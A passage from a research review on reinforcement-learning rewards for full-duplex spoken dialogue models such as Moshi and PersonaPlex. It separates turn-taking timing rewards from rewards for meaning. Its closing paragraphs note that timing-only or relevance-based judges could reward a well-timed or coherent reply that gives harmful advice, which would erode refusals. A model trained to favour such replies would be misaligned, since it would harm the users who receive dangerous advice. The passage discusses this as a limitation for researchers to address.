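The answer rating barely changed, while PersonaPlex responded more quickly at the end of a turn and more reliably after interruptions. Its delay after an interruption rose in one evaluation and fell in the other, so the timing gains depend partly on the test setup. The contrast with Hsiao and colleagues' result supports using a guard, but it doesn't measure the guard's effect, because the two experiments used different models and timing rewards.

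Jung and colleagues went further and directed the two rewards at different decisions. At each step, Moshi's text output amounts to a choice between padding and a word, followed by a choice of word. The probability of word $w$ in situation $s$ is therefore

$$
\pi_\theta(w\mid s)=\pi_\theta(\text{speak}\mid s)\,\pi_\theta(w\mid s,\text{speak})
$$

The timing reward acts on the first factor and the reward for meaning on the second. Making the model more likely to speak therefore raises the probability of every word in the same proportion. The separation isn't complete, because both factors come from the same weights. In tests on Moshi with three random seeds, models trained with this method cut in less often during pauses and answered faster after interruptions than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and their answers received comparable ratings.

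A single score for conversation can hide a loss of meaning. In *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that rates meaning and timing separately, so developers can see which has changed. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to compare only the rhythm of two replies and ignore the quality of the answers. Such a judge could rate the better-timed reply higher even if that reply gave harmful advice.

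Training that protects answer quality doesn't necessarily protect refusals. Jung and colleagues used a judge that scored replies on relevance and coherence, which harmful instructions can also have. The judge in *WavAlign* had the same limitation. To protect refusals, developers would have to include harmful requests in the training and reward the model for declining them. In the notes released with their Moshi checkpoint, Ohashi and colleagues list safety-aware rewards or constraints as a direction for future work.
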